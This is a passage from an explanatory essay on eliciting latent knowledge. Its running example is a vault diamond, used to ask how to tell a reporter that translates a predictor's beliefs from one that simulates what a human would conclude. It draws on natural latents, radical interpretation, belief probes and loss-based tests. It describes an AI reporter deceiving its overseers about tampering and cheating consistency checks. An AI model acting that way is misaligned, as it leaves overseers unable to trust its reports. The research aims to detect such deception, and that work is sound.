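Demski also proposes a definition of translation that doesn't match words one at a time. "Left" and "right" depend on where a speaker is facing, but "west" and "east" let people in different positions compare what they believe. A shared perspective for humans and the predictor would be a probability distribution that covers both the events humans ask about and the predictor's whole computation. The answer to a question about an event $X$ is then the probability of $X$ given that computation. If we use the human's own distribution, $P_H$, the contrast with the human simulator is easy to state, with $z$ again standing for the predictor's internal state and $\omega$ for the human's observations:

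$$\text{Demski's reporter: } P_H(X \mid z) \qquad\qquad \text{Human simulator: } P_H(X \mid \omega).$$

Renaming the parts of $z$ does no harm, as long as $P_H$ captures how each part is correlated with the diamond. The two reporters are also more similar than they first appeared. Demski's reporter would say what a human would conclude after unlimited thought about everything inside the predictor.

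Demski calls this version "a bit absurd", since it amounts to asking people to study the predictor and see what they can work out. Still, Demski thinks we could never rationally trust another reporter over this one, because if those people would judge another reporter to be better, they could take its advice into account. But $P_H$ must already cover ways the world might be that humans haven't thought of, and specify what human questions would mean in them, so we would have to solve part of the translation problem before we could use it as a translator.

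### Natural latents

John Wentworth and David Lorell give conditions that guarantee a translation in *Natural Latents* (2025). They consider two agents who assign the same probabilities to everything they can observe but explain their observations with different latent variables. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be two parts of the observations and $\Lambda$ a variable in one agent's model. $\Lambda$ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

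- **Mediation:** once we know $\Lambda$, learning $X_1$ tells us nothing more about $X_2$.
- **Redundancy:** we can work out $\Lambda$ from $X_1$ alone, and also from $X_2$ alone.

Suppose the other agent's model has a variable $M$ that also meets the mediation condition. Then $\Lambda$ is a function of $M$, so anyone who knows $M$ can work out $\Lambda$.

The proof for the exact case starts from redundancy, which means that $\Lambda = f(X_1) = g(X_2)$ for some functions $f$ and $g$. By mediation, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent given any value of $M$, so $f(X_1)$ and $g(X_2)$ are too. But these two quantities are always equal, and independent quantities that are always equal must be constant. Each value of $M$ therefore determines a single value of $\Lambda$. If $M$ is also a natural latent, the same argument shows that $\Lambda$ determines $M$, so each variable can be translated into the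 other.

A bent coin nearly meets both conditions. After 10,000 tosses, either half of the record is enough to estimate the coin's rate of heads, and someone who knows that rate learns nothing about one half from the other. If a second person describes the coin by where its weight lies, and that description also accounts for everything the two halves have in common, it must determine the rate of heads. Wentworth and Lorell show that the result holds approximately when the conditions hold approximately, and that no weaker conditions would guarantee a translation without further assumptions.

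For the vault, let $X_1$ be the camera's picture and $X_2$ the reading of a scale under the pedestal. Unless someone tampers with them, each shows whether the diamond is there. A predictor with variables that explain why the picture and the scale agree must contain that information, whatever terms it uses. Relabelling those variables changes the function that translates them but doesn't prevent translation, because the observations stay the same. This is a substantial reply to the worry that the predictor's states could mean anything.

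It is weakest in case D. If a thief fools the camera and the scale together, both still register the diamond. We can recover from either instrument whether the instruments register a diamond, but not whether the diamond is there. If such thefts happen once in 10,000 cases, the two variables differ only that often. The approximate theorem limits the average error, so it permits a translation that is wrong in exactly those cases. A later inspection by hand would help if we could count it among the observations.

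The assumption that both agents make the same predictions is also doubtful. The owner needs the predictor because it forecasts the effects of complicated plans better than she can, and she most needs a translation for those plans.

### Miasma and jade

In these examples, the human has a word for the thing in question, and the problem is to determine which of the predictor's states the word matches. An ontology mismatch can be worse. Christiano and colleagues imagine humans who think in terms of solid objects and an AI that thinks in terms of atoms, or an AI that forecasts social events from principles that don't involve anyone's preferences. They worry most about a "messy" mismatch, in which humans wouldn't even recognise the AI's concepts as abstractions.

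Christiano and colleagues give the example of humans who think that miasma, or bad air, causes flu, and an AI that has a model of viruses. If ten guests at a party fall ill together, Christiano and colleagues would want the AI to say that miasma was present, because the humans use the word to explain a pattern that has a real cause. If a terrorist used the guest list to poison everyone on it, they would want the AI to say that there was no miasma, even though the humans might think there was.

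Several translations of "miasma" seem reasonable, and they don't all give these answers.

| "Miasma" translated as | Flu spreads at a party | Someone poisons the guests | Foul air from a swamp, but nobody falls ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germs in the air | Present | Absent | Absent |
| Whatever makes people in one place ill together | Present | Present | Absent |
| Foul air from rotting matter | Absent | Absent | Present |

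The humans' theory implied that these things go together. Only the first translation gives the two answers ARC prefers, but the third is closest to what people who believed in miasma would have said the word meant. The predictor represents the germs, the poison and the swamp correctly, so no fact about it could settle which translation to choose. Any fact that did would have to come from how the humans used the word, and they never had to choose between these meanings. Christiano and colleagues accept that the boundaries are fuzzy here, and regard what the AI should say as a philosophical question.

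c.trout's example is jade. In 1763, a century before mineralogists found that "jade" covered two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, an owner keeps a lump of jadeite in the vault. What she really cares about is jadeite, though she doesn't know it. The predictor forecasts that a plan will turn the lump into nephrite. Asked whether the jade is still there, a simple translator answers "yes". The question doesn't seem ambiguous to her, and the answer leaves out what matters most.

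c.trout would like the reporter to add a warning: "Yes, but this answer glosses over details beyond your ken." To decide when to give one, the reporter would consider the ways in which humans might later refine their concepts and check whether the answer changes. Suppose there are three equally likely refinements of "jade", which apply it to both minerals, to nephrite only or to jadeite only. "The jade is in the vault" is then true, true and false. Writing these values as 1, 1 and 0, the average is 2/3 and the variance is 2/9, so the reporter gives the warning. For the stolen diamond in D, refinements that separate natural from synthetic diamonds would give 0 every time, with a variance of zero, and the reporter simply answers "no".

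A reporter that answers in the refined vocabulary without saying so can mislead people. c.trout imagines people who don't distinguish moonshine from water and are guarding a bottle of moonshine that they call "water". A robber swaps it for a bottle of real water. A reporter that had adopted the later meaning would say that the bottle of water was still there, which would be true in its vocabulary but would mislead them. If the reporter instead warns people when it uses a refined meaning, more of its answers will come with warnings as the predictor's understanding goes further beyond ours. The owner must then either trust plans she can't evaluate or limit the system to plans she understands, which gives up much of the reason for building it.

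### Questions with one right answer

ARC avoids most of these difficulties by requiring the reporter to answer only questions that already mean something to the human and would have an unambiguous answer for someone who understood what was happening. The reporter doesn't have to explain viruses or decide what counts as miasma. Christiano and colleagues call this narrow elicitation and think it may be enough for safety, because if AI systems keep people safe, those people can work out the harder questions later. If it ever became unclear whether people were alive and healthy, something would already have gone wrong.

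The restriction removes the cases where several translations are equally good and give different answers. Complete relabellings remain, but they don't change the answers. The choice between reporting on the diamond and reporting on the human's conclusion also remains, because "Is the diamond in the room?" has one right answer in D and the human simulator gets it wrong.

Some questions that look ambiguous are closely related to questions with clear answers. Christiano and colleagues discuss an AI that describes the world as constantly changing fields. It should say "yes" when asked whether a chair is the same one as a minute ago, since that is how humans explain why the chair looks the same. If someone replaced the chair piece by piece during that minute, it would be debatable whether it was still the same chair, but plainly wrong to say that nothing had happened to it. They make the same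 point about a strawberry that an AI has built from scratch. It may be unclear whether it counts as a strawberry, but it clearly didn't grow on a plant.

The owner of the jade could use this approach by asking, "Has anyone done anything to the stone?" Unlike "Is it still jade?", that question has a single answer that serves her, and she could have asked it in 1763. The approach works only if she could describe what happened to the stone. Christiano and colleagues don't expect narrow elicitation to reveal that tiny machines in a man's brain nudged him to pick 7 when someone asked him for a random number, because the humans would have attributed his choice to chance anyway. If jadeite could turn into nephrite through a process that nobody in 1763 would have distinguished from ordinary ageing, a reporter could meet ARC's standard and still leave her thinking the stone was safe.

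## Telling a false belief from a simulated human

Suppose the owner stages case D, the theft behind a flawless false feed, and the reporter answers "yes". She can't tell from this answer alone whether the reporter is a human simulator. A direct translator is supposed to answer "no" in D, but it will also answer "yes" if the predictor wrongly represents the diamond as still there.

By definition, the predictor represents the truth in a divergence case. The owner can't guarantee such a case by arranging the theft and the false feed, because the predictor might not represent them correctly.

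| What the predictor represents | Its forecast video | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The theft and the false feed | A diamond | No | Yes |
| Neither | A diamond | Yes | Yes |
| The theft but not the false feed | An empty pedestal | No | No |

She can recognise the last row from the forecast. The other two rows have the same forecast, so if the answer is "yes", she can't tell from the video whether the predictor missed the theft or the reporter failed to pass it on.

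### Belief and meaning

In "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme" (1974), Davidson imagines someone who sees a ketch sail past and calls it a handsome yawl. Both boats have two masts, but they differ in where the smaller one stands. The speaker may have misjudged the mast's position, or may use "yawl" for what other people call a ketch. What people say depends on what they believe and what their words mean, so we can't infer either from a remark without assuming something about the other. Davidson called the task of working out both from scratch "radical interpretation".

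The reporter's "yes" has the same two explanations. Either the predictor represents the diamond as there and the reporter translates that, or the predictor represents the theft and the reporter gives the answer a human would reach.

Davidson started from a principle of charity, on which the interpreter assumes that the speaker is mostly right. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, explain that this assumption applies to obvious matters, such as whether it is raining, and leaves room for many errors elsewhere. If we applied it to D alone, it would favour reading the reporter as a human simulator. On that reading, the predictor is right that the diamond is gone, and "yes" correctly reports what a human would conclude. If the reporter is instead a direct translator, the predictor mistakenly believes that the diamond is still there. But having to assume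 this mistake is a poor reason to conclude that the reporter is a human simulator, since a predictor could easily be wrong about a kind of tampering it has never encountered.

David Lewis's version of charity, on which we attribute to others the errors we would have made with their evidence and training, seems better suited to the vault case. A mistake about this feed would be surprising if the predictor had learned from thousands of videos in which thieves interfered with cameras, but we should expect a mistake if it had learned from no such videos.

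Lewis and Davidson also disagreed about what information the interpreter may use. According to Chalmers's *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Davidson's interpreter has only the subject's behaviour, while Lewis's has all the physical facts about the subject. In Chalmers's version for AI, the interpreter starts from a network's weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, along with relevant facts about its environment. The owner is in this position, so she can look for evidence of the predictor's beliefs without relying on the reporter.

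Davidson thought that some choices between interpretations would remain even after we had all the evidence, and he compared them to the choice between Fahrenheit and Celsius. But if the two explanations of "yes" lead us to expect different things of the predictor, choosing between them is not like choosing a temperature scale.

### ARC's criteria for knowledge

Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of what it means for a model to know something. They offer seven informal criteria that together strongly suggest a model knew a better answer than the one it gave, but they don't claim that knowledge requires all seven.

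Case D meets three of these easily. The question is about something in the world, and its meaning is clear both in D and in the training cases. "Yes" and "no" are very different answers. The diamond also has observable effects that people roughly understand: it reflects light, presses on a scale and can be picked up. The false feed hides only the first.

Another criterion is that the system understands how humans use the relevant words, including in hypothetical cases. This rules out a reporter that translates with a faulty dictionary, as in the relabelled interpretations discussed earlier. It doesn't help us choose between the two explanations of "yes", because a human simulator must also understand very well how people use words.

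The remaining three criteria concern the predictor's loss:

- The loss from different forecasts would change if the diamond's fate were different.
- Some feature of the predictor's computation correlates robustly with the diamond's presence, and this correlation causes the loss to be lower.
- Because of that feature, the forecast for this particular case scores much better than it would have if the diamond had been there.

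In cases A and B, what the camera shows depends on the diamond, so a predictor that tracks the diamond makes better forecasts. In D, the camera shows a diamond whether or not there is one. If the feed stays flawless to the end of the video, predicting a diamond on screen scores equally well either way, so D fails the last criterion.

### A screen that tears

Things are different if evidence of the theft eventually reaches the camera. In an earlier example, a thief put a fake screen in front of the lens, and it tore long after he had left. Suppose such a screen has a 20% chance of tearing before the video ends and revealing an empty pedestal. A predictor that represents the theft gives this event a probability of 0.2, while one that represents the diamond as still there gives it 0.001. If the loss is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the predictor gave to what happened, the two predictors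 have the following losses.

| Predictor | Loss if the screen tears | Loss if it doesn't | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Represents the theft | 1.61 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| Takes the diamond to be there | 6.91 | 0.001 | 1.38 |

More generally, if the true chance of the clue is $q$ and the mistaken predictor gives it a probability of $\varepsilon$, representing the theft lowers the average loss by

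$$q \ln\frac{q}{\varepsilon} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

This is zero only when $q = \varepsilon$, so training favours the predictor that represents the theft whenever the theft makes some visible difference.

The owner can use the clue too. She asks about the diamond at a moment before any tear, shows the human only the video up to that moment, and then checks the predictor's forecast for the rest. If the predictor gives a 20% chance to a torn screen with an empty pedestal behind it, it has taken the theft into account, and a reporter that answers "yes" isn't translating. The pedestal has to be empty in the forecast, because a tear alone would show only that someone had put up a screen. If the human's part of the video included the tear, a human simulator would also answer "no", and she couldn't tell it from a direct translator.

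If the predictor assigns almost no probability to an empty pedestal, it probably failed to detect the theft. That explains how a direct translator could have answered "yes", but doesn't show that the reporter is one, because a human simulator would have given the same answer. She would need to find another theft, one that the predictor does detect.

This works because a forecast is something like a bet. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that we can learn how strongly a person believes something by paying her under a rule that rewards honest probabilities, but that we can't pay a language model. The predictor's loss also rewards honest probabilities, but only about what the camera will show.

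The clue doesn't have to actually occur. The owner could add a final step to the plan, in which someone disconnects the false feed, and see whether the forecast for the longer plan shows a diamond. She can describe that step for a theft she has staged herself, because she knows which cable to name, but not when the search proposes a plan with tampering she doesn't know about.

Finally, suppose that no clue could reach the sensors, whatever anyone did. One predictor might still work out that the thief takes the diamond and then predict the false picture. Another might have learned only that plans of this sort end with a diamond on screen, and compute nothing about the room. Their losses are identical, so the loss does not favour either. The first predictor represents the theft even though D fails ARC's last criterion, because it uses the same variable that is useful for its predictions in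 B. The second has no belief about the diamond in D, so a direct translator would have nothing definite to report. There is still a fact about which predictor the owner has, but she would have to examine the computation to find it.

### Comparing many answers

When a single case contains no clue, the pattern of answers over many cases may still help. Christiano and colleagues describe a robber who will take the diamond unless the vault stops him. Some plans share a feature that looks innocent but helps to corrupt the camera, such as repeatedly reading one location in the computer's memory. The predictor accounts for this and, among plans with the feature, predicts tampering in 49% and a successful defence in 1%, so the diamond looks safe in about half. The human notices the feature but thinks tampering and a successful defence are equally unlikely, so when she sees a diamond on screen, she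 finds the two explanations about equally plausible.

We can add a mistaken predictor that swaps the two chances because it believes the feature protects the diamond. It also predicts that the diamond will look safe in about half of these cases, so its forecasts of the picture are equally good.

| Reporter and predictor | Reports tampering | Reports that the diamond is safe | Reports both |
|---|---|---|---|
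| Direct translator, correct predictor | 49% | 1% | About 0.5% |
| Direct translator, mistaken predictor | 1% | 49% | About 0.5% |
| Human simulator, either predictor | 25% | 25% | Under 1% |

The human simulator is less likely to report tampering when it reports safety, because either alone would explain the picture. If the two reports were independent, it would give both in about 6% of cases. The two direct translators do report them independently.

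The test works only if the human is unsure what she is seeing. In D she is confident that the diamond is there, so the human simulator's answers would be close to those of a translator for a mistaken predictor. Christiano and colleagues also describe how a reporter could cheat by simulating the human, finding pairs of events whose correlations look suspicious, and adjusting its answers to hide those correlations.

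### Four standards for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein would credit the predictor with a belief about the diamond if something inside it marked "the diamond is in the room" as true or false and the predictor relied on that mark in its forecasts. They propose four standards that such a representation can meet to varying degrees.

**Accuracy** requires the marks to be mostly right on questions where we know the answer and expect the model to know it too. Otherwise, true beliefs couldn't help explain the model's success. But on any set of settled questions, other properties coincide with truth, such as being true and easy to check online. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein examined probes that had identified true statements of common facts more than 80% of the time. When they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. In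 cases A, B and C, what a human would conclude also coincides with truth. We can't require accuracy in case D, because there we are unsure whether the predictor is right. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest finding true beliefs first, then using the same method to look for false ones.

**Coherence** requires the marks to be consistent with logic and meaning, so a sentence and its negation should get opposite marks, and paraphrases should get the same mark. Researchers can check this without knowing the answers. For example, exactly one of "the number of stars in the Milky Way is odd" and "the number of stars in the Milky Way is even" should be marked true. But false beliefs can also be coherent, so the things most Westerners believe could pass the test, as could everything a human would believe after watching the false feed.

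**Uniformity** requires one way of reading the marks to work for every subject. The owner could then develop a method on cities and numbers, where she knows the truth, and apply it to the vault. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found some evidence against uniformity in language models, where the pattern that indicated truth differed even between positive and negative statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein treat uniformity as a practical standard, which better tools might make easier to meet. But even a perfectly uniform method might track human opinion instead of the truth, because human opinion also extends to every subject.

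**Use** comes closest to distinguishing whether the diamond is there from whether the human thinks it is. It requires the model to rely on the mark as it would on a belief. Suppose a language model recommends an umbrella to someone who wants to stay dry. If researchers shift its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity and it then recommends a newspaper, this is evidence that it was using the representation as a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein worry that nobody understands a language model's overall procedure. An honest model and a deceptive one would both do better with true beliefs, but they would act on them differently.

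The predictor is an easier case because we know its job is to forecast. If we overwrite its diamond variable with "gone", its forecast of what a torn screen would reveal should change. If we overwrite its variable for what the human will conclude, its forecast of whether she calls the police should change, but its forecast of the pedestal behind the screen should not. Once the owner has identified the diamond variable this way, she can read its value in D. If the value is "gone" and the reporter answers "yes", the reporter isn't translating. If the value is "in the room", the predictor is mistaken. This assumes that the variable means the same in D as it did where she tested it, which is harder to check when the theft leaves no clue.

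Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied the four standards to language models. Large models did well on accuracy, and shifting their activations along the probes' directions reliably changed their behaviour. Coherence was moderate, and the directions were consistent across subjects when the probes were trained on diverse data. These results make the owner's plan more plausible, although researchers can measure accuracy only on statements whose truth they know.

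### Whose belief is it?

Chalmers wants researchers to build "thought logging" systems, which would list an AI system's judgements, goals and other attitudes as they change. He argues that finding active concepts isn't enough, because "kill" and "humans" could both be active in a system that represents "don't kill humans". Finding a whole proposition isn't enough either, since the system might believe it, want it to be true or merely be supposing it. If the predictor understands the theft in D, a log might include these two entries:

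- Judgement (probability 0.99): the diamond is gone.
- Judgement (probability 0.99): people who watch the video will believe that the diamond is in the room.

The second entry contains the proposition that the diamond is in the room, but only as something other people believe. A researcher whose probe detected that proposition might conclude that the predictor had a false belief. The researcher could correct this mistake with the full log, but Chalmers acknowledges that nobody has a broad and reliable way to produce one.

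He deliberately sets a low standard for having an attitude. He allows "generalized" attitudes that don't require a mind, so even a thermostat can represent the temperature. He explains what a state represents by the information it carries and how the system uses it, and notes that few philosophers think either is enough alone. The predictor's diamond variable could meet both criteria.

One difficulty Chalmers raises is that researchers usually need to know the truth to train a probe. They know it for a board game such as Othello, but often not for realistic situations. Another comes from Putnam's view that what a state represents depends partly on its surroundings, which an interpreter who sees only the network would miss. Chalmers suggests that a description such as "the clear liquid around here" can often stand in for "water". In the vault, if we wrongly described the predictor's state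 as being about "the gem that appears on this camera", we could no longer make the distinction we care about, between the diamond and a picture of it.

Chalmers also answers critics who say that AI systems are too unreliable to have beliefs. He says that if a system keeps giving the same wrong answer, this suggests it has a false belief. That is reasonable when the system's answers directly express its beliefs. But a human simulator would answer "yes" in D every time, even if the predictor knew that the diamond was gone.

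### One belief behind sixteen answers

Asking the same question repeatedly is a weak test, but one could ask different questions that all depend on the same belief. Smolin and Wilder (2026) did this with nine models in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They used 500 cases in each of three areas: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the hidden-role game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher result. For each case, they gave the model 16 separate prompts. Three asked how likely the event was, and 13 asked for decisions, such as whether to take a bet at stated odds.

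If the model has a degree of belief $z$ between 0 and 1, this one number should predict all 16 responses. For a decision $j$ between two actions, Smolin and Wilder assume that

$$\operatorname{logit} \Pr(a_j = 1 \mid z) = \alpha_j + \beta_j \operatorname{logit}(z), \qquad \beta_j > 0,$$

where $\operatorname{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ and $a_j = 1$ is the action that suits the event's being true. Because $\beta_j$ is positive, a stronger belief always makes that action more likely. The probability the model states when asked for a number is centred on $z$, which fixes the scale. Without restrictions like these, a single number could encode any behaviour. In a post on the work, Wilder, in *Do LLMs have beliefs*, adds that we can rationalise any behaviour by attributing sufficiently bizarre beliefs and preferences.

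The researchers estimated $z$ from some of a model's responses and used it to predict the others. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked responses correctly about 80–95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and accounted for 60–90% of the variation. Predictions for weaker models were much worse. For the best models, a single stated probability predicted over 90% as well as all the other responses combined. Beliefs also changed as models reasoned. In the two models tested, about half of the variation in stated probabilities for the same case depended on which line of reasoning the model had already written.

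Smolin and Wilder present these as results about prediction, and accept that a sceptic could grant them all and still deny that the models have beliefs. The vault raises a more specific problem. Suppose we ask the reporter sixteen questions about D, including how likely it is that the diamond is there, whether to call the police and whether to accept a bet. A direct translator for a mistaken predictor will answer like someone confident that the diamond is there. So will a human simulator, because the human would be confident. A value of $z$ close to 1 predicts all the answers in both cases, and the human simulator's answers are just as coherent because it imitates a consistent person.

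The method could do more if some of the sixteen outputs bypassed the reporter. For example, the owner might include the predictor's forecast of what a torn screen would reveal. If the predictor is mistaken, one number can predict both the reporter's "yes" and the forecast of a diamond behind the screen. If the reporter is simulating a human, its answers fit a number near 1 and the forecast fits a number near 0. Smolin and Wilder found no detectable improvement when they gave their models two latent numbers instead of one, but all their outputs were answers from the language model. A second number would also add almost nothing to the overall score if only five of 500 cases were like D, because the two numbers would agree in the other 495.

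They also checked whether a model's responses contained information about the truth that $z$ lacked, and for capable models there was usually little. The owner could run a similar check by staging many false feeds and removing the diamond in half of them. Suppose the reporter answers "yes" with equal confidence throughout, but the predictor forecasts an empty pedestal behind the screen mainly when she has removed the diamond. Then the predictor is tracking the diamond, and a false belief can't explain the reporter's answers. If the forecasts are the same in both halves, the predictor has probably failed to detect the thefts, and she still doesn't know what the reporter would have done with a predictor that detected them.
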